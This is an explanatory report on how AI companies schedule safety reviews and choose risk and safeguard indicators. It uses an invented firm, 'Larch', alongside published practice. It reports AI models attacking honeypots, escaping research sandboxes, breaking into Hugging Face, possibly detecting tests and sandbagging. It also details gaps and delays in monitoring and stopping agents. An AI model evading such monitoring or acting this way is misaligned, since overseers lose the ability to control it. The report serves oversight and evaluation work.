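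- **Growth:** A full assessment is due when a model reaches four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed one. It is also due when post-training has raised a model's scores on a fixed set of tests by 10 percent since its last full assessment.

| Month in 2027 | What happens | Trigger | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Staff get Larch 1 on January 18 | Event | Full assessment before they do |
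| February | Nothing due | None | Time to improve the tests |
| March | Larch releases Larch 1 on March 8 | Event and date | Updated assessment before release; safeguard check at the end of the month |
| April | Training of Larch R begins | Event | Safety documents, dissent report and senior approval |
| May | Larch R passes four times the effective compute of Larch 1 | Growth | Full assessment of Larch R |
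| June | Staff get Larch R on June 1 | Event and date | Updated assessment before they do; review of the whole company as of June 15 |
| July | An update raises Larch 1's scores by 6 percent | Event | Quick comparison with the January version; no full assessment |
| August | Larch R is about to get permission to start training runs without human approval | Event | Review of its behavior and of the monitoring around it |
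| September | Another update raises Larch 1's scores by a further 7 percent | Growth and date | Full assessment before the update goes out; safeguard check at the end of the month |
| October | Staff get Larch 2 | Event | Full assessment before they do |
| November | Larch releases Larch 2 | Event | Updated assessment before release |
| December | The year ends | Date | Review of the whole company and of the safety framework |

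The May review follows from the growth rule. Larch R uses three times as much computing power as Larch 1, and better methods make its training 1.5 times as efficient, so the finished model will have 4.5 times the effective compute. If the efficiency gain applies throughout training, the model will pass the fourfold mark when the run is about 89 percent complete. Larch will therefore learn something about the model's abilities before training ends and before any researcher depends on it.

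The September review shows why the baseline matters. Gains of 6 and 7 percent are each below the 10 percent limit, but together they come to 13.4 percent (1.06 × 1.07 = 1.134). If Larch had compared the September version only with July's, it would have released the update without a full assessment.

Suppose Larch also adopts Anthropic's off-cycle rule, and determines on June 1 that Larch R poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has publicly analyzed. An analysis of Larch R would be due by July 1. The report on the whole company, which has a coverage date of June 15, would be due by July 15. Larch could meet both deadlines with one document by publishing the report two weeks early, but if that would rush the work, it should publish the shorter analysis first.

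Slow studies need to be scheduled separately. If a laboratory trial with novices takes five months, Larch has to start it in June to have a result in time for the November release, before Larch 2 exists. Larch could run the trial with Larch R, a stronger model, under strict controls. If Larch R gave novices little help, this would be fairly good evidence that Larch 2 would also give little help, provided that other tests showed Larch 2 was no better at biology. A worrying result would be harder to apply to Larch 2, which is weaker and might not give the same help.

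If Larch reviewed its models only at release, only the March and November assessments would remain. Staff would use Larch 1 for seven weeks before anyone assessed it. Larch would never review Larch R, its most capable model for most of the year, even when the model gained the ability to start training runs by itself. The company would also learn nothing from Larch R's training. Larch 1's two updates might not count as releases, in which case its users would have a noticeably stronger model than the one Larch assessed.

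A release-only schedule could also miss safeguard failures. If the classifiers on Larch 1 stopped working the day after its release, the schedule would give nobody a reason to check them until November, and that review might look only at Larch 2. With the fuller calendar, the end-of-March check should find the failure within about three weeks. A failure on April 1 could still go undetected until the June review, so Larch would need continuous monitoring to catch it sooner.

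The event triggers work only if the people who run the reviews hear about the events. A product launch is hard to miss, but an engineer might grant Larch R its new permission in August through a small change to a settings file, without the reviewers hearing about it. Larch could prevent this by setting up the system to block such a change until the safety team approves it.

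## Choosing indicators of what models can do and tend to do

Once a company has set its review dates, it must decide what to measure. Risk indicators, which show whether danger is rising, vary greatly in cost and speed. An automated test can run on every saved version of a model, while a laboratory trial with volunteers takes months. Each kind can mislead, some by making a model look safer than it is and others by making it look more dangerous.

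### Tests of dangerous ability

The most common risk indicator is a score on tasks that resemble part of a catastrophe, such as attacking software. These scores can quickly stop being useful as models approach the maximum. In OpenAI's assessment of Astra, the model that reached the company's critical level for hacking, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

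A test can't measure further improvement once a model gets a perfect score, so Astra's successor could be far more dangerous and get the same result. OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the answers during training. It therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

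Twenty cases are enough to show a large jump in a model's success rate but not to track small gains. Each case counts for five percentage points, and if a model solves 10 of the 20, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 27 to 73 percent.

OpenAI's critical level concerns attacks on well-protected real systems, so the company also had experts direct Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. The model broke out of the browser and ran commands on the host computer. This kind of test resembles a real attack much more closely than a benchmark does, but it requires scarce experts and is hard to repeat in the same form on the next model.

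A test result is only a lower bound on a model's ability, because the model may have failed only because testers gave it poor tools or too little computing power. Google tries to test models with the tools and computing power an attacker might use, and reasons that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out dangerous abilities than its own testers do. OpenAI reported hacking results for Astra measured with the access it gives people doing defensive security work, not with the ordinary product's restrictions.

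Repeating the automated tests is cheap. Most of the expense lies in writing new ones as models max out the old.

### Trials that measure how much a model helps people

Another weakness of biology tests is that they consist mostly of written questions and short tasks, while laboratory work also requires steady hands, the right materials and the patience to repeat a failed procedure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed to find out how much this matters.

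Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The volunteers received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

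Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. Among volunteers who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7 percent of the AI group and 62.5 percent of the internet group succeeded at this task, a statistically significant difference.

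This doesn't show that the models were useless, because nine successes in all were too few to establish much about the trial's main question. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

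The models in the trial often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is weak evidence about late-2026 models, which may make fewer such errors. It also doesn't address Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which concerns well-funded teams that lack a world-leading specialist.

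A company could not run such a trial for every model. Each volunteer had 39 four-hour sessions, so full attendance would have taken about 24,000 hours across all volunteers, and an equipped laboratory adds to the cost. Trials are probably best used as an occasional check on the written tests. If novices gain little from a model that scores like an expert, the company knows that those scores overstate practical help, at least for models of about that strength. The next trial should use progress through the steps as its main outcome, because almost everyone will fail to finish the whole procedure.

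### Tests of what a model tends to do

Propensity tests put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and record what it does. OpenAI built one from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test its models had been working on when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI added "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security systems that a model might attack instead of doing its assigned task. With production safeguards unable to intervene, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the honeypots in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had refused to allow an action.

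These tests run automatically, so staff can repeat them throughout training. But each scenario covers only one kind of misbehavior, and the honeypot test came from a failure that had already happened. OpenAI had also focused on training Astra to stay within its authorized scope, which is what the tests measure. Astra may have become better behaved in general, or only in situations that resemble its training. Distinguishing between the two requires scenarios quite different from those in training.

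Even if a model never misbehaves in n independent tests, its true rate of misbehavior could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. After 100 clean tests, that upper limit is 3 percent. If the model then does a million tasks a day, and one in a thousand puts it in a situation like those tested, it could misbehave up to about 30 times a day.

A more basic problem is that a model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will keep meeting its standard for misaligned models, partly because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". The news aggregator PulseAugur reports that METR agreed the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was low, but was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested could weaken the alignment results.

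Google treats a related ability as a danger sign in itself. Its framework has a level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level when it can discover enough about its setting, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control without further safeguards. Once a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses the misalignment risk, including the risk from internal use.

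A company should report a model's score for good behavior alongside how often the model seems to detect that it is being tested, and compare that score with records of the model's ordinary work. Those records are harder to interpret because nobody designed the situations and serious misbehavior may be rare, but ordinary work gives the model fewer cues that it is being tested.

Companies also need to interpret propensity results alongside a model's abilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) judged that some internal agents could start a small rogue deployment and plausibly had a motive to do so. A weaker model with the same motive would have posed less risk.

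### How far AI speeds up the company's own research

If AI speeds up AI research, every other dangerous ability may arrive sooner, leaving a company less time to prepare safeguards. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups its measurements of this speedup into inputs, process and outputs.

Inputs are the easiest to collect because the company can read them from its usage records every day. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every human workday. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000. But these figures measure effort rather than progress, so an agent that fails at a task ten times adds more to them than one that succeeds on the first try.

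OpenAI also estimates how many research tasks its agents complete without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. This share varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the complex code that serves models to users.

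The 46 percent figure implies that research goes at most 1.85 times as fast (1/0.54). This limit assumes that agents do 46 percent of all research work instantly and nobody has to check it, while people need the usual time for the other 54 percent. The actual speedup is smaller because people do check the work, and experiments have to wait for computing power.

The mix of tasks can also distort the trend, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. The percentage will understate the gain if they assign harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn which tasks suit an agent. A company can avoid this by also running every new model on a fixed set of past tasks, as long as it keeps the solutions out of the training data.

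Success rates also depend on which tasks are counted. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, pointed out that OpenAI's September charts excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50 percent, when the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. In the same figures, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human help, so a success did not necessarily mean that the model had completed the task on its own.

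It is easy to ask staff how much AI speeds them up, but their answers are poor evidence. The LessWrong commenter wunan relayed figures from an Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median speedup of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. A few very high answers probably pulled up the mean. The commenter did not believe the figures because an earlier METR study had found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

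Anthropic's February Risk Report relied partly on a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the survey among the report's main unpublished evidence, alongside internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing may have influenced the answers.

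Outputs are closer to what the company wants to know, but they have many causes. In August, OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. Its computing power had also grown, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents.

Direct tests of research ability are also becoming too easy to measure further progress. According to the system card that wunan discussed, all of Anthropic's tests in this area were close to saturation, meaning that models were getting nearly the maximum score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that METR has the same problem with public models, whose research abilities are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

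### When research counts as automated

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in either of two ways. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those employees cost. If the employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would meet the threshold.

The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this to apply, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend, if it continues, will lead to even greater acceleration.

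Anthropic gives the example of a ninefold yearly gain, threefold from computing power and threefold from better training methods. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, so the yearly gain becomes 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

The example also shows how demanding the test is. AI can improve training methods more easily than it can build data centers. If computing power still grew only threefold, methods would have to improve 27-fold in the year to reach 81, which is three years of ordinary improvement (3 × 3 × 3). Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

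Anthropic revised this definition twice in 2026. The February version, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described AI that "could compress two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers told Anthropic that this language was unclear, and it published a clearer definition in April. It described the changes as mostly clarifications, though some were substantive.

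In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research dramatically but the overall rate of progress stayed flat because progress was getting harder for other reasons. It reasoned that the two effects might continue to cancel each other out. The threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which the company admits has been difficult to define in measurable terms.

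That reading of the aim is reasonable, but it makes the threshold a poor early warning. For example, if AI were already doing most of the research and a chip shortage was holding back progress, progress could jump within months once the shortage ended. A company should track its best estimate of AI's contribution even when the overall rate looks normal. thezvi made a related complaint about the February version, which had no step between the models of the time and a level thezvi equated with the start of the singularity. Anthropic's current policy says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

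Google's framework covers the same ground with two separate thresholds.

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Faster progress | Twice the baseline rate, plausibly because of AI and likely to accelerate further | Use of the model has made AI progress accelerate "substantially" from historical rates |
| Automated work | Models could replace all research scientists and research engineers | A model can fully automate the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI capabilities |
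| Cost allowed for automated work | Up to five times that of the people | About the same as that of the people |
| Relationship | Meeting either condition crosses one threshold | Each is a threshold of its own |

Models could reach Google's threshold for faster progress earlier, since an increase of 40 or 50 percent might well count as substantial. But because Google gives no number, it can decide what "substantially" means after it has seen the data. Anthropic's definition is more cautious on cost. If capable models become cheaper to run over time, they will be able to replace researchers at five times the cost before they can at the same cost.

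Google also accepts its own research progress as evidence for both thresholds. In biology, an outsider might try harder than Google to bring out a model's abilities, but Google doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. Its own researchers' results with a model are therefore a better guide to the model's full ability than test results would be in other fields.

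### Measuring the rate of progress

A definition based on the rate of progress requires measuring that rate, and the best public attempt took a lot of staff time. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

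METR's main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

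The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

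The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, those with clear answers. AP (2026) omitted this qualification when it summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Small differences in wording matter even more when an estimate is close to a limit. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative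 than "less than two".

METR was right about the wording. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so whether the number is above or below 2 means very little. Anyone who receives such an indicator should see the uncertainty range and the reasons for it.

### Keeping or dropping an indicator

A company that never drops an indicator will fill its reviews with results that are no longer informative. An indicator is worth keeping if some plausible result would change a decision. For that, the score must have room to move, its margin of error must be smaller than the change the company cares about, and the result must arrive in time to affect the decision. Testers should also be able to show that they tried hard to bring out the model's ability, for example by reporting that giving it better tools no longer raised the score. If the company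 has started training models on material very similar to the test, it needs a new test.

Larch, the invented company with the 2027 review calendar, might apply these criteria as follows.

| Indicator | How often | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written biology test on which the last three models scored above 95 percent | Every saved version | Replace | It can't show further improvement |
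| Hacking test built from 20 recent flaws | Every full assessment | Keep, with new flaws each quarter | Models may learn the old answers |
| Laboratory trial with novices | Once a year | Keep | It shows whether written tests still overstate practical help |
| Honeypot tests | Every significant training run | Keep, with new scenarios | A clean result on familiar scenarios proves little |
| Staff survey about speed | Twice a year | Drop as a measurement of acceleration | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
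| Success without help on a fixed set of research tasks | Every month | Keep | The mix of tasks stays the same |
| Rate of progress across several models | June and December | Keep, and report a range | It is slow and uncertain, but closest to the threshold |

A company that stops using a test should still monitor the danger it measured. thezvi noticed that Anthropic's February policy no longer had a category for cyberattacks, which OpenAI and Google both track, and wondered whether this was because the models would pass every test. Whatever Anthropic's reason, a company should replace a test with a harder one once its models reach the top score. Larch should run both tests on the same model at least once, so that it can connect the two sets of scores and see the longer trend.

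The old test can still have a minor use. If a new model does badly on questions that earlier models answered easily, either something is wrong with the testing or the model is deliberately underperforming, and staff should find out which.

A team could also make its model look safer by dropping a measurement once the results become worrying. Larch should therefore require a written reason for each change to what is measured, and approval from someone whose launch doesn't depend on the result.

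## Choosing indicators of whether safeguards work

A high score on a hacking test shows that a model could help an attacker, but not whether the model's safeguards would stop that attacker. Such a test also could not have revealed that the classifiers were off on Anthropic's contractor platforms. A company therefore needs safeguard indicators too, and should pair one with each risk indicator, because the protection it needs depends on how dangerous the model is.

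### Matching protection to danger

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, sets out a method for making these pairs. It takes the terms "key risk indicator" and "key control indicator" from older industries. A company first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it promises not to exceed. It then writes if-then rules: if a risk indicator reaches a certain value, a safeguard indicator must reach a matching value. If the company can't meet the safeguard value, it pauses development until it can.

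Campos and colleagues give a fictional example using Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model solves 60 percent of them, the company must protect the model against theft at "security level 3" to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. They admit that linking a test score to a real risk in this way is still hard.

The risk a model would pose without safeguards, the share of that risk the safeguards remove, and the risk the company will accept are related, so any two determine the third. Suppose that Larch, the invented company, estimates that its new model would have a 5 percent chance per year of contributing to a $500 million cyberattack if it had no safeguards. Larch will accept a 1 percent chance, so its safeguards must remove at least 80 percent of the risk (1 − 1/5). If the next model does better on the hacking test and experts estimate its risk without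 safeguards at 20 percent, the safeguards must remove at least 95 percent (1 − 1/20). Safeguards that were adequate for the first model can therefore be inadequate for the second, even if they remove the same share of the risk.

A safeguard's coverage matters as much as its strength. Suppose Larch's classifier blocks 95 percent of the attacks it scans but runs on only 90 percent of traffic. If attacks are spread evenly across traffic, it blocks 85.5 percent of them (0.95 × 0.90). The remaining risk is 2.9 percent a year, nearly three times what Larch accepts.

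Larch also can't be sure the 95 percent figure is right. If testers make 200 attempts and 10 get through, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that gets through runs from about 2.4 to 9 percent. If the true share were 9 percent, the yearly risk would be 1.8 percent even with full coverage. The whole interval falls below 5 percent only if three or fewer of the 200 attempts get through.

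All of this depends on the estimates of 5 and 20 percent, which are expert guesses. The calculation is still worth doing because it gives Larch a rough idea of how much its safeguards must improve before the stronger model arrives.

Campos and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard indicator. Containment indicators measure how hard it is to steal or gain access to the model. Deployment indicators measure how well the protections hold up against misuse, for instance by counting successful bypasses per month. Assurance indicators measure evidence that a dangerous model won't cause harm, such as the share of its internal components that researchers can reverse engineer accurately. In early 2025, no method could give strong assurance of this kind for a large language model. A company may therefore have a good risk indicator for misalignment but no adequate safeguard indicator to pair with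 it.

### Usable measures and published values

**Resistance to misuse.** Testers try to get forbidden help from a protected model, and the company reports how often they succeed. In a 2025 paper on an early version of its classifiers, Anthropic reported that 86 percent of attempts succeeded against an unprotected model and 4.4 percent against a protected one. The test used 10,000 model-generated attempts, so it is weaker evidence of how well the classifiers would resist a patient human expert. Anthropic also reported that refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. Companies should always publish the change in harmless refusals, since a classifier that blocked every request would have a perfect score for resistance.

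One indicator is the share of internal use that staff or software monitor. According to AINews, OpenAI's figures from March 2026 put the unmonitored share of its internal coding agents' activity below 0.1 percent, mostly in custom or local setups. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote that its monitoring had not covered all training runs and other work in which models used tools. This does not necessarily contradict the March figure, which covered only the coding agents and left out much of the company's research.

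OpenAI has since widened its monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. This information comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, the company's fullest account of its safeguards so far. A reader still can't tell how OpenAI checks that it has found every internal use involving tools. A company could check by comparing its monitoring logs with its bills for computing power, which should include work that the monitoring missed.

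Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, about 20 percent as much as the activity it covers, OpenAI estimated in August. A team short of computing power therefore has a reason to monitor less, so someone outside that team should report how much activity is monitored.

**Time from alert to human review.** OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. For the highest-priority alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that in one real case, on September 20, the system detected the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later.

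**Time to stop a workload.** OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a research job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that each job needs permission whenever it requests more output from the model, and the system refuses permission to jobs that staff have stopped. Most of the delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. If Control Room fails, the jobs it covers also stop. By November it covered all research on frontier models, and OpenAI was adding other research.

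The 35-second figure covers only the time after somebody decides to stop the job. In the September case, staff took two and a half hours to stop the work, more than 250 times as long. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds could take 900 actions in that time. Control Room could have shortened only the last step, because it doesn't speed up a decision left to people. If OpenAI used all the time allowed by its August targets, it would stop a job about 61 minutes after the system picked up the activity. The target for pausing covers only the highest-priority alerts, and 日本時事新聞 doesn't report what priority this one had. A company should therefore publish the total time from the first worrying action to the last, as well as the time taken by the fastest step.

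None of these times covers behavior that the monitoring missed altogether. To estimate how much it misses, a company can plant known examples of bad behavior in its records and count how many the system finds. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI does a related assessment of how easy a model is to monitor before releasing it. A model that cheats is easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to do so in its reasoning.

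**Overdue corrective actions** are fixes that a company promised after an incident, test or audit and hasn't finished by the due date. Counting them takes little effort and no new science. Companies should report the age and seriousness of each item along with the count, because one unrepaired hole in a security boundary can matter more than thirty late documents.

**Results of security tests.** OpenAI continually tests its security by having groups of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break out of its research environment, according to 日本時事新聞. The useful indicators are how many serious weaknesses the tests find, how long staff take to repair them, and how many recur. The first is ambiguous by itself, since a rise may mean weaker security or better testers.

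| Measure | What companies have published | What no company is known to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to misuse | Success rates in particular tests | A regular estimate of successful misuse in real traffic |
| Share of internal use under monitoring | EconoTimes: all of OpenAI's internal uses with tools | Coverage by type of work, with an outside check of the total |
| Alert to human review | 日本時事新聞: three minutes in one OpenAI case | Typical and slowest times for all serious alerts |
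| Time to stop a workload | OpenAI: 35 seconds from the decision | Typical and slowest times from the first worrying action |
| Overdue corrective actions | Progress on selected repairs | The number, age and seriousness of overdue items |
| Security tests | Descriptions of tests and some of the findings | Serious weaknesses per test, and the time to repair them |

Some of these figures could help an attacker, especially if they show which weaknesses remain unfixed. That is a good reason to withhold the details, but not the number of late repairs or the typical time to review an alert.

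### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic publishes another kind of indicator. With the third version of its policy, in February 2026, it introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for improving its safeguards, and it reports publicly on its progress. thezvi listed several of the original goals:

- July 1, 2026: a roadmap for policymakers;
- October 1, 2026: assessments of whether Claude follows its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave;
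- January 1, 2027: "world-class" internal teams that attack the company's own defenses, fully automated investigation of attacks, and movement towards an "eyes on everything" state for internal development;
- July 1, 2027: better security in many areas.

In April, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by launching a set of "moonshot" research projects and finishing an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects under way.

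Dated public goals are valuable because outsiders can see when a company is late. However, the two goals Anthropic has completed don't show that its work made anyone safer. Launching a project doesn't guarantee a result, and the company could have written the report on data without changing its rules. Some of the remaining goals are hard to grade because there is no agreed test for a "world-class" team, and almost any new monitoring would count as movement towards "eyes on everything". Anthropic could turn that last goal into a safeguard indicator by promising to monitor a stated share of internal activity by January 1.

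thezvi also objected that these are public goals and not commitments, and wondered whether Anthropic had chosen that status to avoid violating SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Anthropic can change the Roadmap whenever it likes, although it says it will try to avoid making the goals less ambitious. The weak status has one advantage, since a company that risks no fine for missing a goal can afford to set a harder one. But Anthropic sets the goals, can revise them and grades the results, so the grades are most useful to readers who keep the earlier versions and compare them.

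### Texas City and the wrong safety number

The oil industry learned from an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City that a company can measure safety carefully and still measure the wrong thing. On March 23, 2005, workers there overfilled a 170-foot distillation tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapor cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

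The tower's level gauge covered only the lowest part. Shortly before the explosion, it showed less than 10 feet of liquid, and falling, when the real level was about 158 feet. A separate alarm for high levels was out of order and didn't sound. Its failure gave the operators a reassuring indicator, much like the absence of alarms on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

The managers had a similar problem with the refinery as a whole. They paid close attention to personal injury rates, which were low but mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and cuts. In its 2007 report, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, concluded that the low rates had given a false picture of process safety, which means the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. Meanwhile, cost cuts and pressure to produce had weakened maintenance and training. The same stack had already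 had eight serious releases, and the tower had run too full in most of its previous startups, but BP had not investigated these events.

At the board's urging, BP also set up an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The Baker Panel studied all five of BP's refineries in the United States and reported in January 2007. It found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, and that the company didn't always promptly correct the weaknesses its own reviews had found. The panel found problems at every refinery, so poor management at Texas City alone can't explain them.

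BP's injury figures may have been accurate, but better handrails and gloves, which prevent injuries, don't control the level of liquid in a tower. An AI company would make the same mistake if it treated a fall in rude or inaccurate answers as evidence that its models were less likely to help with a biological weapon. Complaints about such answers are frequent and easy to count, so they can dominate a safety report even though they have little to do with catastrophic risk.

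### Leading and lagging indicators

The UK Health and Safety Executive's guide *Developing Process Safety Indicators* (HSG254, 2006) recommends two indicators for every important safeguard. A leading indicator shows whether people are doing what keeps the safeguard working, such as testing safety-critical alarms on time. A lagging indicator shows whether the safeguard has failed to achieve its purpose, for example by counting the times an alarm didn't sound when it should have.

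In SaferAI's pairing, Campos and colleagues match a safeguard to the danger it has to control, while HSG254 pairs a leading and a lagging indicator for the same safeguard. For a classifier, the leading indicator could be the share of weekly checks that staff complete on every platform, and the lagging indicator could be the hours of traffic that the classifier should have scanned but didn't. If staff complete every check and still find unscanned traffic, either the checks are poorly designed or the list of platforms is incomplete. If they skip checks and find no unscanned traffic, the company may have been lucky so far.

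The Chemical Safety Board also asked for an industry standard on such indicators, and the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 754 in 2010. It sorts indicators into four tiers, from serious releases down to weaknesses in daily management. The first two tiers are meant for public reporting, while companies mainly use the other two inside each plant. An AI company could adapt the four tiers like this.

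| Tier | At a refinery | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release with serious consequences, such as a death or a costly fire | A model breaks into another company's systems, or gives substantial help to someone who causes serious harm |
| 2 | A release with lesser consequences | A model reaches the internet without permission but does little damage |
| 3 | A challenge to a safety system, such as pressure beyond the safe limit | One safeguard fails and the next one stops the model, or a check finds a classifier switched off |
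| 4 | Weaknesses in management and discipline, such as late inspections | Overdue repairs, late reviews and missed stopping drills |

On this scale, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face belongs in Tier 1. The gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms probably belongs in Tier 3, since staff found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic's Roadmap goals are closest to Tier 4.

The mapping works best for Tier 4, because a late repair means much the same thing in any industry. It works less well at the top, because the American standard defines many releases by the weight of material that escapes within an hour, and dangerous advice has no comparable unit. One correct sentence could be more dangerous than a hundred pages of errors. A large chemical leak is usually noticeable, but a harmful answer can look like any other text, and the company may never learn what the user did with it. A count of zero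 in Tier 1 is therefore less reassuring for an AI company than for a refinery.

Using the tiers also means assuming that smaller failures warn of larger ones. That is reasonable at a plant that runs the same process for years, where leaks and late inspections can share a cause with a later explosion. But a new model may bring a danger that no earlier model could have caused, so there would be no small incidents to count. Tier 3 alerts could increase because the models behave worse, people use them more, or the monitoring has improved.

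Even the rate is hard to define. Refineries divide the number of Tier 1 events by hours worked and multiply by 200,000, roughly the hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. AI companies could use hours of agent activity instead, but these can grow very quickly. If activity rose tenfold in a year and serious incidents doubled, the rate would fall by 80 percent even though the public faced twice as many incidents. A company should therefore publish the count beside the rate, and the count is more important for the most serious events.

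### When a target spoils the measure

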